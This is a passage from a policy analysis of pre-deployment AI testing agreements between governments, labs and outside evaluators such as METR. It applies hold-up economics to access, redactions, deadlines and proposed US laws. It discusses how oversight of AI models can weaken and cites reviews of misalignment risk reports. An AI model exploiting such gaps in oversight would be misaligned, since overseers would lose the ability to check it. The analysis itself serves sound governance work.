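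The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. The order may have a good reason, since such reports can help attackers choose a model. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The halt makes the centre less useful to labs that want public credit for good results. It also means the testers can no longer threaten to publish a bad result, which was one of the few threats they had.

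The testing agreements have survived this turmoil. Three labs joined in May, between the departures of two directors, and the two older partnerships continued on renegotiated terms. An agreement's survival is therefore poor evidence that its original promises still hold. A lab would be unwise to spend much on the basis of an unwritten promise from the American centre, at least until the centre has a permanent director and a settled chain of command.

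UK AISI has been steadier. It has changed its name once, continued through a change of governing party in 2024, and kept testing more models.

But a stable British institute can still lose access because of decisions in Washington. If Britain's own leadership posed a 5% risk per round and the US government a 15% risk, *d* would be about 0.73 and the limit about 2.7*V*, hardly better than in the 20% case above. These figures probably overstate the danger, since Britain's loss of access in September lasted only 17 days, and missing one round does much less harm than losing all future ones.

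### What makes the bond stronger

Frequent releases help because a party that breaks a promise soon needs its partner again. Suppose the annual discount factor is 0.72. If the lab released two models a year instead of one, *d* would be about 0.85 per release, and the limit would rise from 2.6*V* to 5.6*V*. Anthropic and OpenAI each launched several models between June and September 2026. The benefit depends on testers getting most of those models and on each test being worth as much as before. A centre too small to test a new model every few weeks will not get the full benefit.

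A lab that wants a government's endorsement has more to lose. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. This suggests that the company saw some value in the testing, though it may also have hoped that a stronger voluntary centre would make stricter laws less likely.

Labs also want other things from the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming. A lab with many federal contracts has a strong reason to keep its promises to the testers, provided the officials who award the contracts care how it treats the testers. But those contracts also make it easier for the government to break its own promises, because the lab would lose too much by ending the relationship.

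Other labs can help to discipline a government. If a government cheats one lab and loses only that lab's trust, it gives up at most 2.6*V* in the 20% case, compared with about 13*V* if all five labs stop trusting it. Macaulay's purchasing agents and salesmen similarly exchanged gossip about bad suppliers. But AI labs are rivals and may be pleased when a government delays a competitor. They are more likely to react if they think they could be next.

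### What makes it weaker

Secrecy makes repeated dealing a weaker safeguard because a party can't punish a breach it doesn't notice. If the partner detects only half of all breaches, the expected loss from each one halves, and the limit falls from 2.6*V* to 1.3*V*. Small cuts in access are especially hard to detect, since a lab can blame a missing log on a software fault. Secret terms also prevent other labs from learning that a government has broken its word.

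In Baker and colleagues' model, an informal promise is reliable only if both sides would keep it in the most tempting case that could arise. A record of keeping it under smaller temptations may therefore be little evidence that it will hold. A lab that has delivered ten models on time may still cut the eleventh test short if a rival is about to launch and each day of delay costs far more than usual. Governments face the same problem when a new model has military uses that earlier ones lacked, because they are then much more tempted to use the testers' access to obtain it.

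Repeated dealing also gives weaker protection when a lab expects to need the government less. This might happen because the lab comes to trust its own tests more, or because its customers stop asking who has checked a model. If the value of cooperation shrinks by 20% every round, starting with the next one, the limit falls to 2.6*V*, the same as with a 20% risk of a break.

The government may not know how much a lab values the relationship. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a relationship in which only one party knows its outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving. If that party has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its outside option so that its partner trusts its promises and works hard, and then to break those promises. If the partner has the bargaining power, the informed party wants to overstate its outside option to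 get a larger share. A lab that controls access has the bargaining power, so it has a motive to exaggerate how much it values government testing. Testers should pay more attention to what a lab gives up for testing, such as days in its launch schedule, than to its praise for the partnership.

### Combining goodwill with a contract

A contract can support goodwill that would be too weak alone. In the 20% case, the lab would gain 3 by cutting the test, but the relationship could deter a gain of at most 2.6. If the lab would also lose a deposit of 1, its gain falls to 2 and it keeps the promise. Without the relationship, the deposit would have to exceed 3. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement.

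Written terms and goodwill can also undermine each other. Some of Macaulay's businessmen complained that a carefully planned contract shows a lack of trust, and that the other side then does only what the document requires. Baker and colleagues add that a good fallback reduces the harm a party suffers from breaching. A government that guarantees itself decent access after a quarrel has less reason to avoid one. It is sensible to use written terms for the version, dates and publication rights, where the temptation to break the agreement is large, and to rely on goodwill for the engineers' help, which is hard to specify in a contract.

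### Signs that the bond is failing

Testers and labs can watch for trouble by recording, for each release, the promised and actual delivery dates, the length of the test, and any requests to change the terms. One bad entry is weak evidence of trouble, because most warning signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Models arrive closer to launch each time | The lab is rushing all its work | The testers |
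| The lab leaves out a model it would once have sent | Another government asked it to | Sometimes the public |
| Launch documents stop mentioning the testers' findings | The findings are classified, or there were none | The public |
| Lawyers answer questions that engineers used to answer | The lab tightened its rules after a leak | The testers |
| Officials raise an unrelated demand just before launch | Another office chose the date without knowing about the launch | The lab |
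| One side breaks a promise and the other does nothing | The breach was trivial | Both sides |

In-house lawyers told Macaulay that their colleagues brought them into a dispute only after failing to settle it themselves, so a lawyer's arrival can be an early warning. The last sign in the table is probably the most serious, because if testers accept a serious breach without changing anything, the lab learns that the next one will have no consequences either. Testers could respond without ending the agreement by no longer building tests tailored to that lab's models until it has delivered a model on the agreed terms.

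## Reducing dependence through reusable tools, outside evaluators and several testers

A lab has less bargaining power over testers who can reuse their work on other labs' models. Contracts and goodwill discourage a partner from taking the quasi-rent, the part of an investment's value that depends on the partnership. Reusable tools and additional testers can reduce the quasi-rent, which helps even when nobody can enforce the agreement.

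### Tests that run on many models

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. A test written in Inspect has three parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver controls how the model works on them, for example by giving it tools. The scorer grades the results by comparing text or using a second model. The tester names the model only when starting the run, so switching to another lab's model can require changing only one setting.

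The exception is a lab's internal interface, which needs its own adapter. A drafter should ask the lab to avoid this by serving the unreleased model through the same interface as its public ones. Testers also still have to study each model and its safeguards.

A government also needs reusable questions. The American centre developed DualChem with Scale AI under a cooperative research agreement, and FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem's 600 realistic questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and their answers could serve good or bad purposes. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. The roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale could have reached that conclusion about the field if any one of those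 models had been unavailable.

In the earlier example, tests costing 16 were worth 24 with the lab's cooperation and 4 elsewhere, so the government expected to get 14 and did not build them. If reusable tools raise the value elsewhere to 12, the quasi-rent falls from 20 to 12. The government gets 12 plus half of the remaining 12, or 18, and builds the tests. The lab also gains 6 from tests that would otherwise not exist.

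Making tests reusable may also make them shallower. The table compares four designs, each costing 16.

| Design | Value with the lab | Value elsewhere | Government's result after paying 16 | Total gain for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tailored tests | 24 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Reusable tests | 24 | 12 | +2 | 8 |
| Reusable but shallower tests | 20 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Deeper tailored tests | 30 | 4 | +1 | 14 |

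A government choosing from this table would build the reusable tests, although the deeper ones would create 6 more in total. Fear of hold-up still distorts its choice by favouring tests that suit every model fairly well. The lab could correct this by paying 2 towards the deeper tests in advance. The government would then come out 3 ahead and the lab 11 ahead.

The table also assumes that a design's value elsewhere affects the bargaining even if the government would never walk away. If only a credible threat to walk away affects the bargaining, the government gets 12 with either of the first two designs and builds neither.

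Tests also become less reliable with use, because the questions could leak each time they are run on a closed model. Testers can hold some questions back and use them rarely. If a new model does much better on the old questions than on equally hard reserved ones, it was probably trained on the old ones.

A government that buys its tests can also become dependent on the supplier. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. But Scale also serves private companies, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The government should keep its own copy of the test questions and the right to have another contractor update them.

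### What outside evaluators can see

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews labs' safety claims, is the best-documented alternative to a government tester. It relies on donations and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is nearly five times the American centre's funding for fiscal 2026, although donors may pay over several years.

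Outside evaluators have no more right to a model than governments do. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) says that several companies have voluntarily given some organisations pre-deployment access. But evaluators can have access when a government does not. On 22 September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that the White House had asked labs to keep from UK AISI. British officials could read the summary, but it was a limited substitute for testing the model themselves, because METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously and a government may be more worried about chemical weapons.

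An outside evaluator protects a lab more than it protects a government. In the earlier example, a lab lost 30 by launching before the government had finished its test. If a completed METR evaluation reassured enough customers to reduce that loss to 15, the government could extract at most 15. METR would have to start well before the launch, because a lab cannot bring in a new tester in the last week. METR also cannot offer classified threat information or protect a lab from the Commerce Department.

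Every additional evaluator is also another place where a lab's secrets could leak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

### METR's dependence on Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic deepened during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

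METR saw far more information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The data METR received included training metrics, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one (METR, quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

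For this deeper assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The earlier review was published in full, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. An evaluator with deeper access will see more information that a lab has commercial reasons to hide, so drafters should set the terms for access and publication together.

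METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the hidden evidence, but they know it exists and can discount the conclusions accordingly. A government that cannot get full publication rights should ask for this right.

Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. By then METR had spent weeks learning about this one company, which exposed it to hold-up. But there are no reports that Anthropic demanded anything in return for continued access, and METR had accepted the redaction rights in advance. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator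 with that worry might soften a report without being asked.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR has since disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

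METR's published findings are evidence against the idea that Anthropic has captured METR. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access later in the year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded, as Anthropic had, that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke this access, and METR has little protection if Anthropic stops tolerating criticism.

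Working with several labs makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted in the report, none of the labs removed information important to its conclusions. A joint report also makes it more obvious when one lab refuses to take part.

Another proposal would use evaluators that don't need labs' money or goodwill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess how the government evaluates frontier models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, so neither side would have to build much. Under the current executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for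 covered models and decides which models meet it. An outside check on those decisions would reduce a lab's exposure to mistakes. It would protect labs less from deliberate government pressure, because the centres depend on government funding, and it would add time when delay is most harmful.

### Second sources

Manufacturers often avoid depending on a single supplier by qualifying a second one. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini's *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) explains why a monopolist might want its customers to have that choice. A customer that must spend money before it can use a product will fear hold-up. The seller makes its promise of reasonable prices believable by inviting a competitor into the market.

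Suppose a manufacturer must spend 16 redesigning its product around a new chip that would then be worth 24 to it. If only one chipmaker sells the chip and the two companies split the 24 equally, the manufacturer gets 12, which is less than the 16 it would spend, so it doesn't redesign and the chipmaker sells nothing. If the chipmaker licenses its design to a rival and competition leaves the manufacturer with 18, the redesign goes ahead. The two chipmakers share the other 6, so the original chipmaker is better off than it would be as the only supplier.

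IBM wanted a second source for the processor in its first personal computer, and Intel licensed the design to AMD. But Intel later declined to give AMD the design of the 386 processor. A second source for one generation of a product does not guarantee one for the next.

Governments cannot easily apply this remedy to AI models, because no other company can supply a lab's newest model. How much that matters depends on what the government wants to know. To learn whether any current model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it may be able to test another lab's model. One worrying result is enough to justify warning the public or preparing defences, even if some labs withhold their models. But the government needs access to a particular lab's new model to learn whether that lab's safeguards work or whether the model behaves differently from the last one.

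The government should sort its planned tests by whether they concern the state of the field or a single model. It can safely spend more on questions about the field, because it can answer them by testing any of several labs' models. For questions about a single model, it should wait for a firm promise of access or limit what it spends. Relying on substitutes is risky, since a lab may withhold its model precisely because it is unlike the others. A reassuring result from a competitor's model would then be misleading.

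### One testing government or several

A second government protects a lab only if its test can replace the first government's test. Suppose again that a lab loses 30 by launching without a finished government test. If a completed British test would reduce that loss to 10, American testers could extract at most 10. But if customers expect both tests, and the lab loses 30 for each one it lacks, the two governments together could extract up to 60.

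At present, testing by an additional government probably increases a lab's exposure. A good British result does not release a lab from American export controls, and each tester takes up engineers' time and learns some of the lab's secrets. The added risk of delay is modest, though, because Britain cannot block a launch.

Common standards could make different governments' tests better substitutes for one another. According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister's written answer of 3 December, UK AISI will publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. If governments accepted one another's results under such standards, a lab could complete a single test for several of them. But the lab would have fewer testers to turn to if those governments agreed on a demand it disliked.

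Having several testers protects governments only if the testers share their findings and can act independently. Britain could not count on American testers in September because the White House was asking labs to withhold the models. Britain has since regained access, and the same written answer said that UK AISI continued to test the most capable models before deployment.

Foreign legislators can also add to a lab's exposure, even when the evaluator is private. On 27 November, a committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic asking for the full text of METR's assessment. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused for the company but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants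 the US Congress to subpoena the company. By opening its records to a few evaluators on terms it controlled, Anthropic had created a document that others could demand.

### Bringing the work inside

Common ownership, which economists call *vertical integration*, would mean nationalising a lab. A government can instead bring only parts of the work inside.

The government could run a copy of the lab's model on its own computers. The lab could then no longer shorten the test or withhold the records of what the model did. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government would control the decisions that the agreement had left open. The testers would be much less exposed during a test, but the lab would be more exposed, because it could not see what officials did with the copy or be sure of getting it back. A cautious lab might send a weaker version. The government would also depend on the lab again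 when it wanted to test the next model.

The lab and the testers could divide control more evenly by placing the model on a neutral third party's machines, with instructions that neither side could change during the test. Developers of secure computation software, such as the American centre's partner OpenMined, are trying to let testers run private questions on a private model without revealing either to the other side. Keeping the questions private would also keep them useful for longer. But testers who can see only the final answers will miss things they would have noticed in the model's written reasoning, so the access terms still have to specify which logs they can see.

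A government could also train its own model. This would keep its testers in practice if the labs stopped cooperating, but they would learn little from it about a lab's next release. Training a model good enough to be a useful comparison would cost far more than the testing.

Placing officials inside labs is much cheaper. At IFP's rate for technical staff, a team the size of METR's at Anthropic would cost about $185,000 for 11 weeks. Officials on site could check whether a software fault really caused a missing log, which would make small cuts in access harder to disguise. In an essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, a lab can end a voluntary placement.

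Embedded officials would also learn mostly about one lab, so the government's investment would become more specific to that lab. The government would be less exposed to hold-up during each test but more exposed between tests, when the lab could threaten to end the placement. If Freeland is right about General Motors and the Fisher brothers, common ownership doesn't remove such dependence either.

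Officials who work alongside a lab's staff may come to share their views or hope for a job there. The problem can reach senior levels of government. In September 2026, the MP Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, after taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest in her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). A testing centre can rotate its embedded staff and bar them from joining the lab for a year or two. Rotation loses some expertise, because each new official has to learn the lab's systems, and a job ban makes it harder to recruit people who already earn less than they could in industry.

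An official embedded in a lab who has signed its confidentiality terms may discover a serious danger and be unable to tell colleagues or the public. Before the placement begins, the agreement should list the kinds of findings that the official must report to the testing centre, and the lab should have no right to redact those reports.

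## Replacing voluntary access with law, and binding the government too

Contracts, goodwill and additional testers all leave a lab free to end the arrangement, but a law can remove that freedom. If a statute entitles the government to three weeks with every new model, a lab cannot demand something in return for access after the testers have prepared. In the running example, the government would receive the full 24 from tests that cost 16. Even if the lab's engineers did only the legal minimum and the tests were worth 18, they would still be worth more than they cost, so the government would build them.

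A government that can compel a test will usually also want to block the model's release until the test is over. If it gains that power, the lab can no longer respond to a threatened delay by releasing the model before testing ends, so officials can demand more from it. Compulsory access can therefore end hold-up by labs but make hold-up by governments worse.

A legal power to block releases can discourage investment in the same way. Suppose a lab can spend 60 preparing a model that will earn 100 if released and nothing if blocked. If officials can block it for any reason, and use that power to bargain for half the 100, the lab would receive only 50, less than it spent, so it does not prepare the model. Officials would be unlikely to ask for money. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand control over what a model says as a condition of release,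 or let one political party's committee use a new model before an election but not the other party's.

### Governments that changed the terms

Governments have long had this kind of power over mines, telephone networks and toll roads. The economist Raymond Vernon called the resulting pattern the *obsolescing bargain* in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which drew on a Harvard study of 187 American multinationals. A government that wants a copper mine offers low taxes, because the ore may turn out to be poor and the company can go elsewhere. Once the mine is producing, the company cannot move it and local officials have learned the business. The old terms now look too generous, and the government asks for more.

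Vernon's evidence was historical, so it is better for understanding how the pattern works than how often it occurs. Stephen Kobrin (1987) looked for the pattern in manufacturing in developing countries and found that it did not generally apply. Companies that keep bringing in new technology have something the government still wants. An AI lab's finished model awaiting release is like the mine, but the lab has some protection because the government will also want its next model. Compulsory access weakens that protection because the lab can no longer withhold the next model in response to bad treatment.

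In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines to find out what stops governments from exploiting companies that have already invested. Telephone companies are a good test because they can't move their cables elsewhere, and voters like low phone bills. Levy and Spiller found that private companies invested where three restraints worked together: limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the rules, and an institution able to enforce both.

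From 1966, a Jamaican commission had wide discretion over telephone prices. Investment suffered, and the state took over the telephone company in 1975. After privatisation in the late 1980s, the company's licence guaranteed it a return of 17.5% to 20% a year, and investment rose sharply. The guarantee was expensive because it gave the company little reason to cut costs. Britain relied on a more flexible rule, under which the regulator could change British Telecom's licence only if the company agreed or a separate competition body found that the public interest required it.

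Five countries are too few to show how much each restraint contributed. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (José Luis Guasch, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Stéphane Straub, 2008) covers a larger sample of 307 water and transport concessions (contracts under which a private company runs a public service), signed in five countries between 1989 and 2000. Renegotiation was less likely if a regulator already existed when the government awarded the contract, and more likely if the contract capped the company's prices.

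That paper is mainly about renegotiations that *companies* wanted. A city cannot easily replace its water company, so the company can hold up the city too. A 2007 companion paper covers renegotiations that governments initiated in the same sample. Having a regulator helped there too, but elections and corruption mattered more than when companies initiated the renegotiation.

In a 2004 book for the World Bank, Guasch reported on a sample of about 1,000 Latin American concessions. The parties renegotiated 17% of the contracts where a regulator existed at the start and 61% of those where none did. Some of the gap probably exists because countries that set up a regulator first may also be better governed in other ways. Renegotiation also isn't always hold-up, because a currency crisis can make the original terms unworkable for everyone.

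In a testing law, the closest equivalent of limited discretion is a short list of dangers that justify delaying a model. Independent review means that someone outside the department that ordered the delay can end it quickly. Both rules belong in the statute, so that a new commerce secretary cannot rewrite them.

### What a deadline is worth

A deadline is the simplest limit on discretion. In the earlier example, each day of delay cost the lab 5, and testers could threaten a 20-day delay. If the law caps the delay at 5 days, the most they can extract falls from 100 to 25.

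| Rule | Longest delay | Most the lab would concede |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary; launching early costs the lab 30 | 20 days | 30 |
| Voluntary; launching early costs 80, because the lab fears for its government contracts | 20 days | 80 |
| Compulsory review with no deadline | 20 days or more | 100 or more |
| Compulsory review, delay capped at 5 days | 5 days | 25 |
| The same cap, but officials can restart the clock twice | 15 days | 75 |

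With the 5-day cap, the lab is slightly less exposed than under the voluntary system, even though it has lost the right to launch early. With a 6-day cap, its exposure is the same under both systems. For a lab that depends on government contracts, compulsory review is safer at any cap below 16 days.

The last row is the most important one to check when reading a bill. Officials do not really have a deadline if they can declare a submission incomplete or restart the review whenever the lab changes the model. The law also has to specify what happens when time runs out, because the cap is only a target if the lab still needs a signature on day 6.

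A strict cap may expire while testers are uncovering something terrible. The law could let an outside reviewer grant another 15 days if the testers submit a serious written finding. Suppose a baseless finding would fool the reviewer one time in five. Testers acting in bad faith could then threaten an average delay of 8 days, and the lab would concede at most 40 to avoid it. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for being able to stop a dangerous launch.

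### Deadlines at the American drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under different kinds of deadlines for decades. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to wait for approval. The new law gave the agency 180 days to decide, but it routinely missed that deadline, and by the late 1980s reviews often took more than two years.

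Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to reviewing 90% of standard applications within 12 months (later 10) and 90% of urgent ones within 6. These deadlines are for completing a review, which can end in a list of deficiencies instead of an approval.

The FDA is under pressure to meet its targets because the fee law expires every five years, even though missing a target does not put a drug on the market. If the agency performed badly, companies could lobby Congress to let the law lapse, and the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. In Williamson's terms, the agency has handed over a hostage. Congress also made a promise by allowing the agency to spend the fees only if its ordinary funding stays above a set level, which discourages Congress from using the fees to replace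 that funding.

The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 GAO report. The fees themselves may not have caused the speedup. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found that the number of reviewers mattered more than who paid them, which suggests that Congress could have achieved the same speed by funding the reviewers with taxes.

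Critics have asked whether the faster reviews are less safe. GAO found that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons barely changed, from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000. The evidence on drugs approved just before a deadline is more worrying. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter and two co-authors found that approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline, and that those drugs were more likely to be withdrawn or to need a severe warning later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter defended the main finding and returned to it in a longer study in 2012. A testing centre with a deadline of 15 working days should expect the same temptation to sign off just before time runs out.

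The other criticism is that fees weaken the FDA's independence. They now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs, and the companies help negotiate the targets every five years. Critics think an agency in that position starts to treat companies as customers. A compulsory fee is safer than a gift, because a company cannot stop paying after a bad result. But hundreds of drug companies share the FDA's fees, while only a handful of labs would fund a testing centre. If five labs split IFP's $84 million budget equally, each would pay about $17 million a year, more than the centre's whole budget for fiscal 2026. A law should set the fee for several years at a time and give the labs no say over it in between.

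Congress has considered something similar for AI. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, an earlier discussion draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the American testing centre from 2027 to 2029. The centre could also have charged fees to large developers and paid technical experts above the normal federal scale. These provisions would have let it hire the staff needed to meet a deadline. Without enough staff, a deadline is dangerous because testers have to choose between letting models through without adequate testing and finding excuses to restart the review period.

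AI testing is harder than drug review. A drug's chemistry stays the same during the review, and the agency judges it using methods that scientists have refined over decades. Testers have days or weeks to examine an AI model, and their tests may be newer than the model.

### What European law already allows

The EU has the most developed legal power over general-purpose models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to change its draft AI Act to cover generative models. Under Article 92 of the final Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission can require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts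 to carry out the evaluation.

The developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission has little control over the launch date. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act sets no maximum length for a restriction. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which can also cancel or reduce a fine. This review is independent, but it would probably take longer than a model stays current.

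### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most in how much they would restrain the government.

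#### The FRONTIER Act

The oldest of the three, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The July text shows in detail how Congress might constrain officials.

The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, rather than send government testers into labs. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A catastrophic risk means, roughly,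 that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A verifier that a lab hires and pays has a reason to be lenient. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counters this incentive by taking away the verifier's licence if a model it has passed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

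The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgment and would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. A developer that ignored an order would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison.

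The bill would put useful limits on the government. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it was adequate. Most importantly, the bill's process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop an official who tried another way.

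That last rule might have changed the events of June 2026, when Commerce used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market without explaining its concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would have had to state its basis and hear the company, unless the danger was too urgent for a hearing first. But the rule covers only actions taken substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited some other reason, or none, could argue that the bill did not apply, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

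The provisional order is the other weak point. A developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, but the secretary chooses the hearing officer and has 30 days to decide. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional claims. If the secretary lifts the provisional order first, there may never be a final order to challenge. The 18-day dispute over Anthropic's models would have fitted within this period.

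If a lab loses 5 for each day of delay, a 45-day order threatens it with a loss of 225, which it cannot avoid by launching early. An official acting in bad faith could impose the order, obtain a concession and withdraw the order before a judge saw it. Court review after a week would reduce the threatened loss to 35, assuming the court acted at once and lifted baseless orders. An order issued for a real emergency should easily survive that review.

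Another clause would let the regulator raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law, which starts at 10²⁶ operations, but not lower it. This would protect smaller developers from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. It would also leave the regulator unable to apply the law to a dangerous model if better methods let someone train one with less computing than that.

#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

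Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on private verifiers. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could require every company to accept them.

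Of the three bills, MONITOR would change the bargaining most because it would create a licensing system. An official could stop a model by doing nothing, without explaining the delay, whereas under the other two bills an official has to act. Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement for the labs if the law included time limits, a right to appeal and a requirement to give reasons. Without these, it would give a statutory basis to the power labs have most reason to fear, which is the power to block a model through delay.

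The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on access. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlined it on 19 November, and the sponsors released a draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the testing centre could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

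This would settle nearly every access problem for testers, but it would put the people who know the labs' secrets, the people who write the standards and the people who can stop a launch in the same department. The sponsors' promises of "due process" and "targeted" emergency powers show that they recognize the problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the safeguards for labs are among those later measures, the government would hold its emergency powers for about a year and a half before the safeguards took effect.

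The table compares the arrangements. "Check the text" marks a point that a lab or legislator should settle before supporting the bill.

| Arrangement | Who can demand access? | Who can delay release? | For how long? | Who reviews the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current American testing | Nobody, formally | Nobody under the agreements; Commerce through export controls | No fixed limit | Depends on the power used |
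| EU AI Act | The European Commission | No approval needed; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed private verifier | The commerce secretary | 45 days, then 90 at a time | The secretary's hearing officer first; a federal court after a final order |
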